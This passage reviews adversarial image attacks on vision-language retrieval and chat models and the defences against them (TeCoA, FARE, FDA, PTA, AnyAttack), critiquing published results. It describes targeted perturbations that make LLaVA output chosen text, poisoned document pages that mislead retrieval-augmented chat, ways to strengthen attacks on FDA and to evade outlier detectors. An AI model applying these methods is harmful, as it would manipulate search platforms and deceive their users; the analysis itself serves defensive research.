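for the worst δ that PGD can find. The new encoder should therefore give the altered dog-treats advert the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if two image embeddings are a distance *d* apart, their cosine similarities to any text differ by at most 2*d*/‖φ₀(*x*)‖. If an attack moves the embedding by only 5% of its length, the advert can gain at most 0.1 in similarity to "bald eagle" or anything else.

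Both methods reduce CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives its average accuracy on 13 classification datasets that neither method used for training. The attacks were two versions of APGD with 100 steps each.

| Image encoder | Unaltered | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
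| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Adversarially trained CLIP encoders also held up against targeted attacks on LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images. The attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as "Sell your stocks". APGD succeeded in all 150 attempts at each budget with the original CLIP, but never with an encoder trained at 4/255.

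### The baselines at reduced strength

Tian and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE with a perturbation strength of 1, presumably 1/255, to keep accuracy on unaltered images close to FDA's. Mao and colleagues originally used this strength for TeCoA, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), but it is half of FARE's lower setting. The attacks were then allowed perturbations two or four times as large as those used in training.

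Stronger adversarial training made CLIP more robust. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders trained at strengths 1 and 4 under a 4/255 attack. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the stronger training raised accuracy under attack from 24.10% to 31.91% for TeCoA and from 10.05% to 17.72% for FARE.

The lower strength did not achieve its purpose either. On ALBEF with Flickr30K, image-to-text R@1 on unaltered images fell from 95.9% to about 91% with TeCoA and FARE, but only to 95.6% with FDA. On BLIP, it fell by 6.9 points with TeCoA, 7.5 with FARE and 0.7 with FDA. (These figures correct for the swapped headings.) The test therefore compares FDA with weak versions of TeCoA and FARE that were still less accurate. It supports the claim that FDA preserves accuracy much better, but it can't show how much full-strength adversarial training would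 protect a retrieval model.

### Why did the baselines make ALBEF easier to attack?

On Flickr30K, TeCoA and FARE both raised the success rates of APGD and MAPGD on ALBEF, at both budgets and in both retrieval directions. In text-to-image retrieval at 2/255, APGD's success rate rose from 14.68% to 19.39% with TeCoA and to 17.29% with FARE. MAPGD's rose from 65.88% to 73.12% with TeCoA and to 70.15% with FARE. The effect on APGD was larger on MSCOCO, where FARE more than doubled the attack's success rate at 4/255, from 14.48% to 32.34%.

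Tian and colleagues suspect that adversarial training disturbed the alignment of images and texts, which TeCoA is supposed to prevent. Their main evidence is a plot of ALBEF's embeddings, reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE. Images and texts are scattered apart with TeCoA and FARE but close together with FDA. The plot is suggestive, but t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups. They also found that similarity scores between images and texts were higher and less variable with FDA than with the undefended model. They did not include TeCoA or FARE in that comparison, so it can't show how those defences affected alignment.

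PGD's results don't fit this explanation well. If poor alignment made it easier to move a picture towards an arbitrary caption, PGD should have benefited too. But on MSCOCO at 4/255, its text-to-image rate fell from 4.71% to 1.57% with TeCoA and 1.40% with FARE. APGD's search seems to stall on most pictures on the undefended ALBEF, and adversarial training may have smoothed the score enough for the search to progress. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain MAPGD's smaller rise. Some of that rise may come from weaker competition for the altered picture, because the retrained models find the right photograph for a caption less often.

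### FDA's gain, attack by attack

Tian and colleagues report that FDA reduces attack success by an average of 18% on ALBEF, 13% on TCL and 53% on BLIP. These averages weight PGD, APGD and MAPGD equally. The next table gives results for each attack separately, using text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30K. Each cell gives the relative reduction in attack success, calculated from the published rates. A minus sign means that the attack succeeded more often with FDA than without it.

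| Model and budget | PGD | APGD | MAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, 2/255 | 0.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| ALBEF, 4/255 | 9.4% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| TCL, 2/255 | 17.2% | 31.4% | −2.7% |
| TCL, 4/255 | 19.4% | 27.7% | −5.6% |
| BLIP, 2/255 | 69.5% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| BLIP, 4/255 | 74.1% | 67.2% | 14.9% |

On BLIP at 2/255, APGD's success rate fell from 63.26% to 18.96%, but MAPGD's fell only from 50.19% to 40.98%. On TCL, MAPGD's rate rose from 66.66% to 68.48%. Tian and colleagues mention a weakness on TCL but attribute it to APGD, although their table shows it for MAPGD.

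The average can also make a tiny change look important. On ALBEF at 2/255, PGD's image-to-text rate fell from 0.71% to 0.35%, which counts in the average as a reduction of about half. In the raw results, the number of target texts in the top five fell from 11 to 6 out of 1,000. Tian and colleagues report an average reduction of 22.26% for ALBEF at this budget, but the six rates in their main table give 17.7%. The same calculation reproduces their averages for BLIP exactly.

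An attacker who knows the model would use whichever attack works best on it, so this table gives the highest of the three text-to-image success rates on Flickr30K.

| Model and budget | No defence | TeCoA | FARE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, 2/255 | 65.88% | 73.12% | 70.15% | 58.66% |
| ALBEF, 4/255 | 80.92% | 85.48% | 86.25% | 75.80% |
| TCL, 2/255 | 70.55% | 66.31% | 67.47% | 68.48% |
| TCL, 4/255 | 81.63% | 80.62% | 81.03% | 86.24% |
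| BLIP, 2/255 | 63.26% | 59.38% | 66.53% | 40.98% |
| BLIP, 4/255 | 86.39% | 88.85% | 92.35% | 60.64% |

FDA is the best of the three defences on ALBEF and BLIP but the worst on TCL. Even on BLIP, the advertiser would get four in ten adverts past it at the smaller budget, averaging the success rates for first place and the top five.

These figures may slightly overstate FDA's performance, because Tian and colleagues tried several choices of layers on the same Flickr30K test and the main table reports the best-scoring choice for each model. The next-best choice averaged 1.5 to 3 points lower.

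More aggressive adversarial training resists targeted attacks better but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tian and colleagues also list results for other versions of TeCoA and FARE on BLIP, without explaining how their training differed. At 2/255, MAPGD's text-to-image success rate was about 27% against this TeCoA and 24% against this FARE, compared with 41% against FDA. APGD did slightly better against both, at about 33% and 30%, but these rates are still below the highest rate against FDA. Image-to-text R@1 on unaltered images dropped from 97.2% to 81.5% with TeCoA and 79.4% with FARE, a loss few search platforms would accept.

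### Is masking the strongest attack on FDA?

Against FDA, MAPGD beats PGD and APGD on all three models. Tian and colleagues call it the strongest adaptive attack, but its results on BLIP suggest that a better one exists.

On the undefended BLIP, APGD did better than MAPGD. With FDA switched on, MAPGD got 599 of 1,000 pictures into the top five at 2/255, and APGD only 256. Both attacks are limited to the same set of perturbations. If both results were scored on the same model with the full captions, as seems likely, at least 343 pictures had a successful perturbation that APGD failed to find, even though it had the correct caption and full access to FDA, while MAPGD worked from a shortened caption. Some of the 70% reduction in APGD's success therefore comes from FDA obstructing APGD's search rather than making the model's ranking safer.

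The results for different layers support the same conclusion. PGD's success rate on the undefended BLIP at 4/255, averaged over both retrieval directions, was 64.09%. It fell to 15.85% with FDA in the first layer of the fusion encoder, but only to 61.09% with FDA in every layer. It is hard to see why subtracting more of a harmful distraction would remove nearly all the protection. MAPGD's rate changed much less, from 71.44% without FDA to 59.32% with FDA in one layer and 65.19% with it in every layer. These results contradict Tian and colleagues' description of FDA as insensitive to such settings.

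Testing only with MAPGD can also miss a weakness that APGD exposes. The version of FDA that works in ALBEF's text encoder made MAPGD far less successful than on the undefended model, but it made APGD more successful. If it had been tested only with MAPGD, it would have looked like the paper's best defence.

Stronger attacks on FDA are possible. An attacker could start APGD from the picture that MAPGD found and refine it with the full caption, or leave out FDA's subtraction when computing gradients but keep it when choosing the best picture. The attacker could also concentrate on the contrastive similarity, since the subtraction takes place in the fusion encoder and directly protects only the second ranking stage. Longer runs might help too, as Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps of APGD for their targeted attacks on LLaVA and found that 500 steps were much less successful. The attack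 success rates against FDA are therefore best read as lower limits.

The same caution applies to FDA's most impressive result. In visual grounding on ALBEF, FDA reduced targeted success by 93.16% at 2/255 and 91.50% at 4/255, and on one of the two test sets the rate was zero in five of six tests. But the attacks were already weak, succeeding at most 11.75% of the time on the undefended model. When an attacker with full access fails completely, the defence may be excellent, or the gradients may have stopped being useful.

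### Adding FDA to adversarial training

For untargeted attacks, Tian and colleagues combined FDA with TeCoA and FARE. They give no untargeted results for FDA alone, so its own effect on these attacks is unknown. The table shows the average reduction in untargeted success compared with the undefended model, over all three attacks and both budgets.

| Task and model | TeCoA | TeCoA + FDA | FARE | FARE + FDA |
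|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, ALBEF | 0.47% | 1.31% | 13.09% | 13.46% |
| Retrieval, BLIP | 28.23% | 32.18% | 22.36% | 25.91% |
| Visual grounding, ALBEF | 39.68% | 40.30% | 34.69% | 39.35% |

In retrieval, FDA added less than one percentage point on ALBEF and about four on BLIP. None of the combinations holds in retrieval against the larger budget of 4/255, where PGD still succeeded in at least 89.96% of cases on BLIP and 96.42% on ALBEF.

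FARE also reduces accuracy on BLIP more than the main untargeted table shows. The table lists FARE's R@1 on unaltered images as 89.70% and 77.72%, but the attack results beside these figures match a different model in the appendix, whose R@1 was 79.40% and 65.64%.

### Limits and newer defences

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that direct subtraction is crude and that their word list may not be the best one. They lacked the hardware to fine-tune a larger model with FDA. They haven't applied it to models without a fusion encoder, such as LLaVA and the Qwen series, though they expect it to work there too. They think FDA has a larger effect on BLIP because BLIP is a more capable model whose encoders capture visual clues better. But BLIP differs from ALBEF and TCL in training data and architecture, and three models are too few to determine which difference matters.

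Newer work still focuses on CLIP as a classifier. *AGFT* (2026) guides adversarial fine-tuning to preserve the alignment of images and texts. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets an image-dependent limit on how far an image's embedding may drift from the original model's. Both address the damage that Tian and colleagues blame for the baselines' poor results on ALBEF.

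Jiang and colleagues' defence requires no retraining. It adds a perturbation to each incoming picture, chosen to push the embedding away from wherever an attacker may have moved it. On STL10 it kept 69.16% accuracy under attack, more than twice the figure for TeCoA at strength 4, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 59.72% to 41.91%. A photo platform could apply the defence once to each uploaded picture, before storing its embedding. However, Jiang and colleagues warn that existing defences of this kind remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them, and an advertiser could account for the counter-perturbation when computing an attack.

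## Does a targeted image keep its rank when the model or the query's wording changes?

In the tests of PGD, APGD and MAPGD, the attacker had a copy of the model that ranked the images and knew the exact caption used as the query. An advertiser rarely has either, because search platforms usually keep their models private and someone looking for an eagle may type "bald eagle", "eagle on a branch" or "big bird of prey".

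Tian and colleagues tested each altered image only on the model they used to compute it. No other study seems to have transferred targeted PGD, APGD or MAPGD images between ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. The evidence on targeted transfer comes from other attacks, mostly on other models.

### Why is a chosen target harder to carry over?

Untargeted images can transfer very well. In the MSCOCO test of decaying steps, images computed on ALBEF had a success rate of about 90% on TCL. To transfer, a targeted image would have to be close to one chosen text in TCL's embedding space.

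A rough calculation suggests that a perturbation that loses all its intended direction in a second model would probably still work for an untargeted attack, but not for a targeted one. Suppose it moves the picture's embedding in a random direction, by as much as the embedding's own length, in a space with 256 dimensions, like ALBEF's. The model then scales the result back to length 1, which divides every similarity by about 1.4. If the picture's similarity to its own caption was 0.50, it is now about 0.35, probably low enough to lose first place. If its similarity to the target text was 0.10, it is now about 0.07, give or take 0.04. That margin is small because a random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06, with any given text, and the scaling reduces this to 0.04.

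Real perturbations keep some of their direction when the model changes, because different models respond to some of the same patterns. But a targeted attacker depends on the part that carries over, while an untargeted attacker can also use the rest. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019), on matching photographs of the same person, makes the related point that nobody can predict whom a picture will resemble after an untargeted attack.

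### Person search

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report figures for both kinds of transfer in *R2TUA*, a study of attacks on models that search surveillance pictures for a person who fits a written description. They trained a network to produce a perturbation from a picture and a false description. The training loss pulls the picture towards the false description and pushes it away from the true one.

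The supplement to *R2TUA* reports two tests of an attack on RaSa, a search model. The first test trained the attack on RaSa itself. The second trained it on a different model, APTM, and appears to have tested it on a version of RaSa trained with random noise.

| R@1 on RaSa | Attack trained on RaSa | Attack trained on APTM |
|---|---|---|
| For the false description (higher is better for the attacker) | 89.43% | 24.76% |
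| For the true description (lower is better for the attacker) | 0.11% | 21.82% |

The noise-trained RaSa had an R@1 of 75.82% without an attack. The transferred attack therefore removed about 71% of its correct results, but it reached the chosen target only a quarter of the time. The noise training may account for some of the fall from 89.43%.

Retraining RaSa on images altered by this attack reduced the targeted R@1 further, to 1.30%. The attack had not been adapted to the retrained model, so this is a weak test of the defence.

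### AnyAttack's noise generator

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a targeted attack designed to transfer to other models. The attack trains one network, the generator, that can produce noise for any target, whereas PGD and APGD run a new optimisation for every picture.

The target is a photograph, for example of an eagle. A CLIP image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, and the generator turns the embedding into a noise pattern. The attacker adds the noise to an unrelated picture, such as the dog treats, and passes the result through the same encoder. A contrastive loss trains the generator to bring the new embedding close to the eagle's and move it away from those of the other photographs in the batch. This training needs no captions or labels, so Zhang, Ye and colleagues could use LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. They then fine-tuned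 the generator on a retrieval dataset. One version also used two extra source models, both trained on ImageNet.

The AnyAttack paper tested its attack on three CLIP models not used as source models, with a budget of 16/255, four times Tian and colleagues' larger budget. An attack succeeds if a caption of the eagle photograph retrieves the altered picture. The table gives text-to-image success rates on MSCOCO, at top 1 and then at top 10. AttackVLM is an earlier attack that optimises each picture separately, here to match a target image. SU is an attack on image classifiers that the AnyAttack paper adapted. Both use the same CLIP source model as AnyAttack.

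| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0.24%, 2.16% | 0.24%, 1.32% | 0.16%, 2.04% |
| SU | 11.11%, 33.34% | 6.19%, 20.07% | 4.88%, 18.39% |
| AnyAttack | 12.63%, 40.86% | 8.20%, 29.11% | 7.64%, 26.83% |
| AnyAttack, extra source models | 17.59%, 56.05% | 15.67%, 53.54% | 14.79%, 53.06% |

AttackVLM did no better than random guessing. The image-to-text rates in the same experiment are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that 500 altered images were tested, although the paper reports 1,000. Picking at random from 500 would succeed 0.2% of the time at top 1 and 2% at top 10.

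These rates are about what guessing would give, which also suggests that the altered pictures competed only with one another. If the collection had included the real photographs, they would have ranked first for most captions, and a failed attack would have scored well below 0.2%. An advertiser also has to outrank real photographs of eagles, so they should expect a success rate below the 15% to 18% in the last row.

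The generator itself accounts for only part of the lead over SU in the last row. With a single source model, it beats SU by just one to three points at top 1. The extra source models, which SU did not have, nearly double the generator's rate on both ViT-L/14 models.

All three attacked models are versions of CLIP, so the pictures did not need the high matching score that ALBEF or BLIP would require. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested BLIP only on writing captions. They compared its captions for the altered pictures with those of the target photographs using CIDEr, on which a good caption typically scores around 100 or more. AnyAttack scored 13.0, and AttackVLM about 3.

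They also asked two chat models from 2024 whether the altered images were relevant to the target's text. GPT-4o mini rated 38% of them at least partially relevant and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated 31%, though partial relevance is much easier to achieve than first place in a ranking.

### Poisoned document pages

Some chat systems search a collection of document pages, stored as images, and answer from the pages they find. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added one altered page to such a collection. The page had to rank first for a chosen question and then make the chat model give a false answer, so the loss combined both aims.

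The attacks used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 250 steps, and the step size fell steadily from about 0.8 to 0.08 on the 0 to 255 scale. The main collection had 1,000 pages. The attacked models were CLIP and two newer models trained for document search, ColPali and GME, each paired with three chat models. The ranges below cover those pairings.

| White-box success | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
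| One question, top 1 | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| One question, top 5 | 100% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Five related questions, top 1 | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| One question, paraphrased after the attack, top 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Each figure for a single question averages only five runs from different starting pages, so one run can change it by 20 points. On a second collection, of 1,538 pages, all three models ranked the altered page first every time.

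Shereen and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 because attacks on CLIP were almost perfect at that level and above. The same budget was not always enough for ColPali and GME, even with full access and 250 steps. The attack also had to control the chat model's answer, which may have lowered the image's rank.

None of this success transferred to other retrieval models, where pages optimized on one model never reached the top five. Optimizing them on several models at once did not help unless the attacked model was among them. These results are much worse than AnyAttack's, but the test was harder because the budget was half as large, real pages competed with the altered one, and CLIP, ColPali and GME differ from each other much more than three versions of CLIP do. Hu and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a single CLIP model removed most of the effect of their QR codes.

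An attacker who does not need to hide the change can more easily have an AI model draw a page for the chosen question. Shereen and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pages contained readable text, which the retrieval models can recognise, and ranked first in all runs on CLIP and GME and in 60% of runs on ColPali.

### From "a photo of an elephant" to "a walking elephant"

A targeted image can lose its rank when the query's wording changes, even if the model stays the same. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an existing attack to optimise an image for "A photo of an elephant". The image ranked first for that query but dropped sharply for "A walking elephant". The attack had raised the image's similarity to one text vector, which encodes the whole phrase, not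 only the elephant.

Their remedy, called Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), replaces the single target with a set of texts that users might plausibly type. If *f* is the image encoder, *g* the text encoder and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the stand-in texts, PTA maximises the average similarity

(1/*n*) Σⱼ cos( *f*(*x* + δ), *g*(*y*ⱼ) ).

For embeddings of length 1, this is the same as maximising the dot product with the average of the text embeddings. The image's embedding therefore moves towards the centre of the likely queries' embeddings rather than towards a single query. Zhu and colleagues' attack on CLIP had a similar purpose but always optimised for the keyword that currently matched the image worst.

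Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested PTA on ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, three models that place images, text and audio in a shared embedding space. The white-box attacks used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. For MSCOCO, they assumed the attacker knows one to three keywords from the query. They collected captions containing those keywords, used some as stand-in texts and kept others as the users' queries. Each cell gives the share of unseen queries for which an altered image ranked first, with a single target text and then with PTA.

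| Keywords known | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 12.50%, 69.94% | 17.38%, 89.04% | 6.38%, 23.31% |
| boat, person | 12.88%, 68.62% | 21.75%, 88.25% | 6.06%, 25.38% |
| boat, person, car | 34.94%, 80.44% | 49.00%, 88.00% | 19.88%, 53.12% |

The average rate across MSCOCO and a second collection, XmediaNet, rose from 46.49% to 77.72%. The single-text attack did much better on XmediaNet, where the queries describe one category, such as an airplane or a bear, than on MSCOCO, where captions that mention a boat can describe very different scenes.

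Two other attacks in the comparison altered images to match a picture of the target instead of a text. Neither got an altered image ranked first for any query, even with full access to the model. This may be partly because an image that perfectly imitates a photograph of a boat can only tie with that photograph, while an image optimised for the text can score higher than any real photograph. AnyAttack also matches images to a picture, so it may have the same weakness in a collection that contains real photographs of the target.

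PTA can also work without gradients if the attacker can query the encoder. Using random search with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 20,000 encoder queries, altered pictures came first for 41.81% of unseen MSCOCO queries on ImageBind and 50.14% on LanguageBind. With a single target text, both rates were under 12%. The platform must reveal its embeddings for this attack, but the attacker doesn't need a source model.

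### How much rewording can an image survive?

Attackers appear to do better in the paraphrasing test on document pages than in the elephant example. Rewording the question made no difference on CLIP and did not reduce the overall success rate on GME. But a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, while two captions that share the word "boat" may have little else in common.

ColPali was the exception, falling from 40–60% to 20%. It keeps a separate vector for each token of the query, finds each token's best match in the image and adds up the results. Individual words may therefore count for more than in a model that compresses the whole query into one vector. This is only a possible explanation, because the result comes from five runs.

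MAPGD hides function words during the attack, but the query most likely contains them, so its results offer some indirect evidence about wording changes for ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. The attack still succeeded often on all three, so a targeted image can keep its rank on these models after that small change. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same images keep their rank when the query has a different verb or an added adjective. Hiding function words might make an image less dependent on phrases like "a photo of", but MAPGD has no alternative texts to prepare the image for changes to content words such as "walking".

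An attacker targeting CLIP may not need to know the topic of a user's question. Shereen and colleagues also optimised a single page for 80% of the questions in their collection and tested it on the remaining 20%. It ranked first for 90% to 98% of those unseen questions on CLIP, but for none on ColPali or GME. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings, the questions form a cluster well away from the pages. An altered page that moves into that cluster can be closer to every question than any real page. The plots for ColPali and GME show no such separation, which Shereen and colleagues think may explain why those models resisted the attack.

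PTA pictures, which fit many queries, can also damage a search engine more than untargeted ones. An untargeted picture mainly drops out of the results for its own queries, but a PTA picture also ranks first for other queries. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues turned 1% of an MSCOCO collection into PTA pictures, R@1 over all queries fell from 41.02% to 20.04% on ImageBind and from 39.62% to 12.26% on LanguageBind. On One-PEACE, it fell by less than five points. Four untargeted attacks lowered R@1 by no more than 4.2 points on any of the three models, even with 10% of the collection altered.

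### Can the platform spot the altered picture?

A picture that ranks high for the wrong query may have an unusual embedding. Many image-text retrieval models place images and texts in different regions of the shared space, so an attack that moves a picture's embedding towards those of texts can take it outside the region where ordinary pictures lie. A platform can look for such outliers.

PTA counters this with a second term in its loss, which keeps the altered picture close to ordinary pictures of the target. A weight, α, sets how much this matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on what the attacker can achieve. Let D be the distance between the average embedding of the likely queries and that of ordinary pictures, and let *r* be how far from the pictures' average the detector lets a picture stray. The smallest possible average squared distance to the queries is then

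( max(D − *r*, 0) )² + σ,

where σ measures how widely the queries are spread. With made-up values of D = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, the first part is 0.09. A stricter detector with *r* = 0.2 raises it to 0.36. No attack can remove σ, which was 0.59 for the retrieval queries but only 0.11 for a classification task in which every text named the same class. The formula assumes that the attacker can put the embedding anywhere, so a real attack with a pixel budget will usually do worse.

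Standard outlier detectors examined the top 50 results for each query. They reduced the single-text attack's average success over both collections from 46.49% to 14.84%. PTA's average was 77.72% without detectors and 61.80% with them, but the two figures come from different pictures, because α was 0 without detectors and 0.4 with them. The detectors' setting also depended on the number of altered pictures among the 50, which a platform would not know.

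Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the altered pictures by suspicion against 100 reference points on LanguageBind. The single-text pictures were nearly always the most suspicious. PTA's retrieval pictures had average ranks between the top 3% and the top 9%, depending on the detector, so "undetectable" is too strong a word for them. A platform that checked the most suspicious tenth of its pictures would probably catch many of them, but it would also have to check a lot of unaltered ones.

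Ordinary image processing, such as the JPEG compression platforms often apply to uploaded pictures, may stop an attack that doesn't account for it, but one that does can still succeed. With compression included in the attack's calculation, PTA succeeded for 52.19% of XmediaNet queries on LanguageBind, compared with 9.87% for the single-text attack. With blurring, the rates were 89.33% and 12.44%.

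TeCoA, the adversarial training that made ALBEF easier to attack, did better on a CLIP model. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the PTA image ranked first for only 4.64% of unseen MSCOCO queries. The rate rose to 24.30% at 16/255 and 64.42% at 32/255, where the change to the picture is much easier to see. There is no figure for the same CLIP model without TeCoA, so it is unclear how much of the resistance at 8/255 comes from the training.
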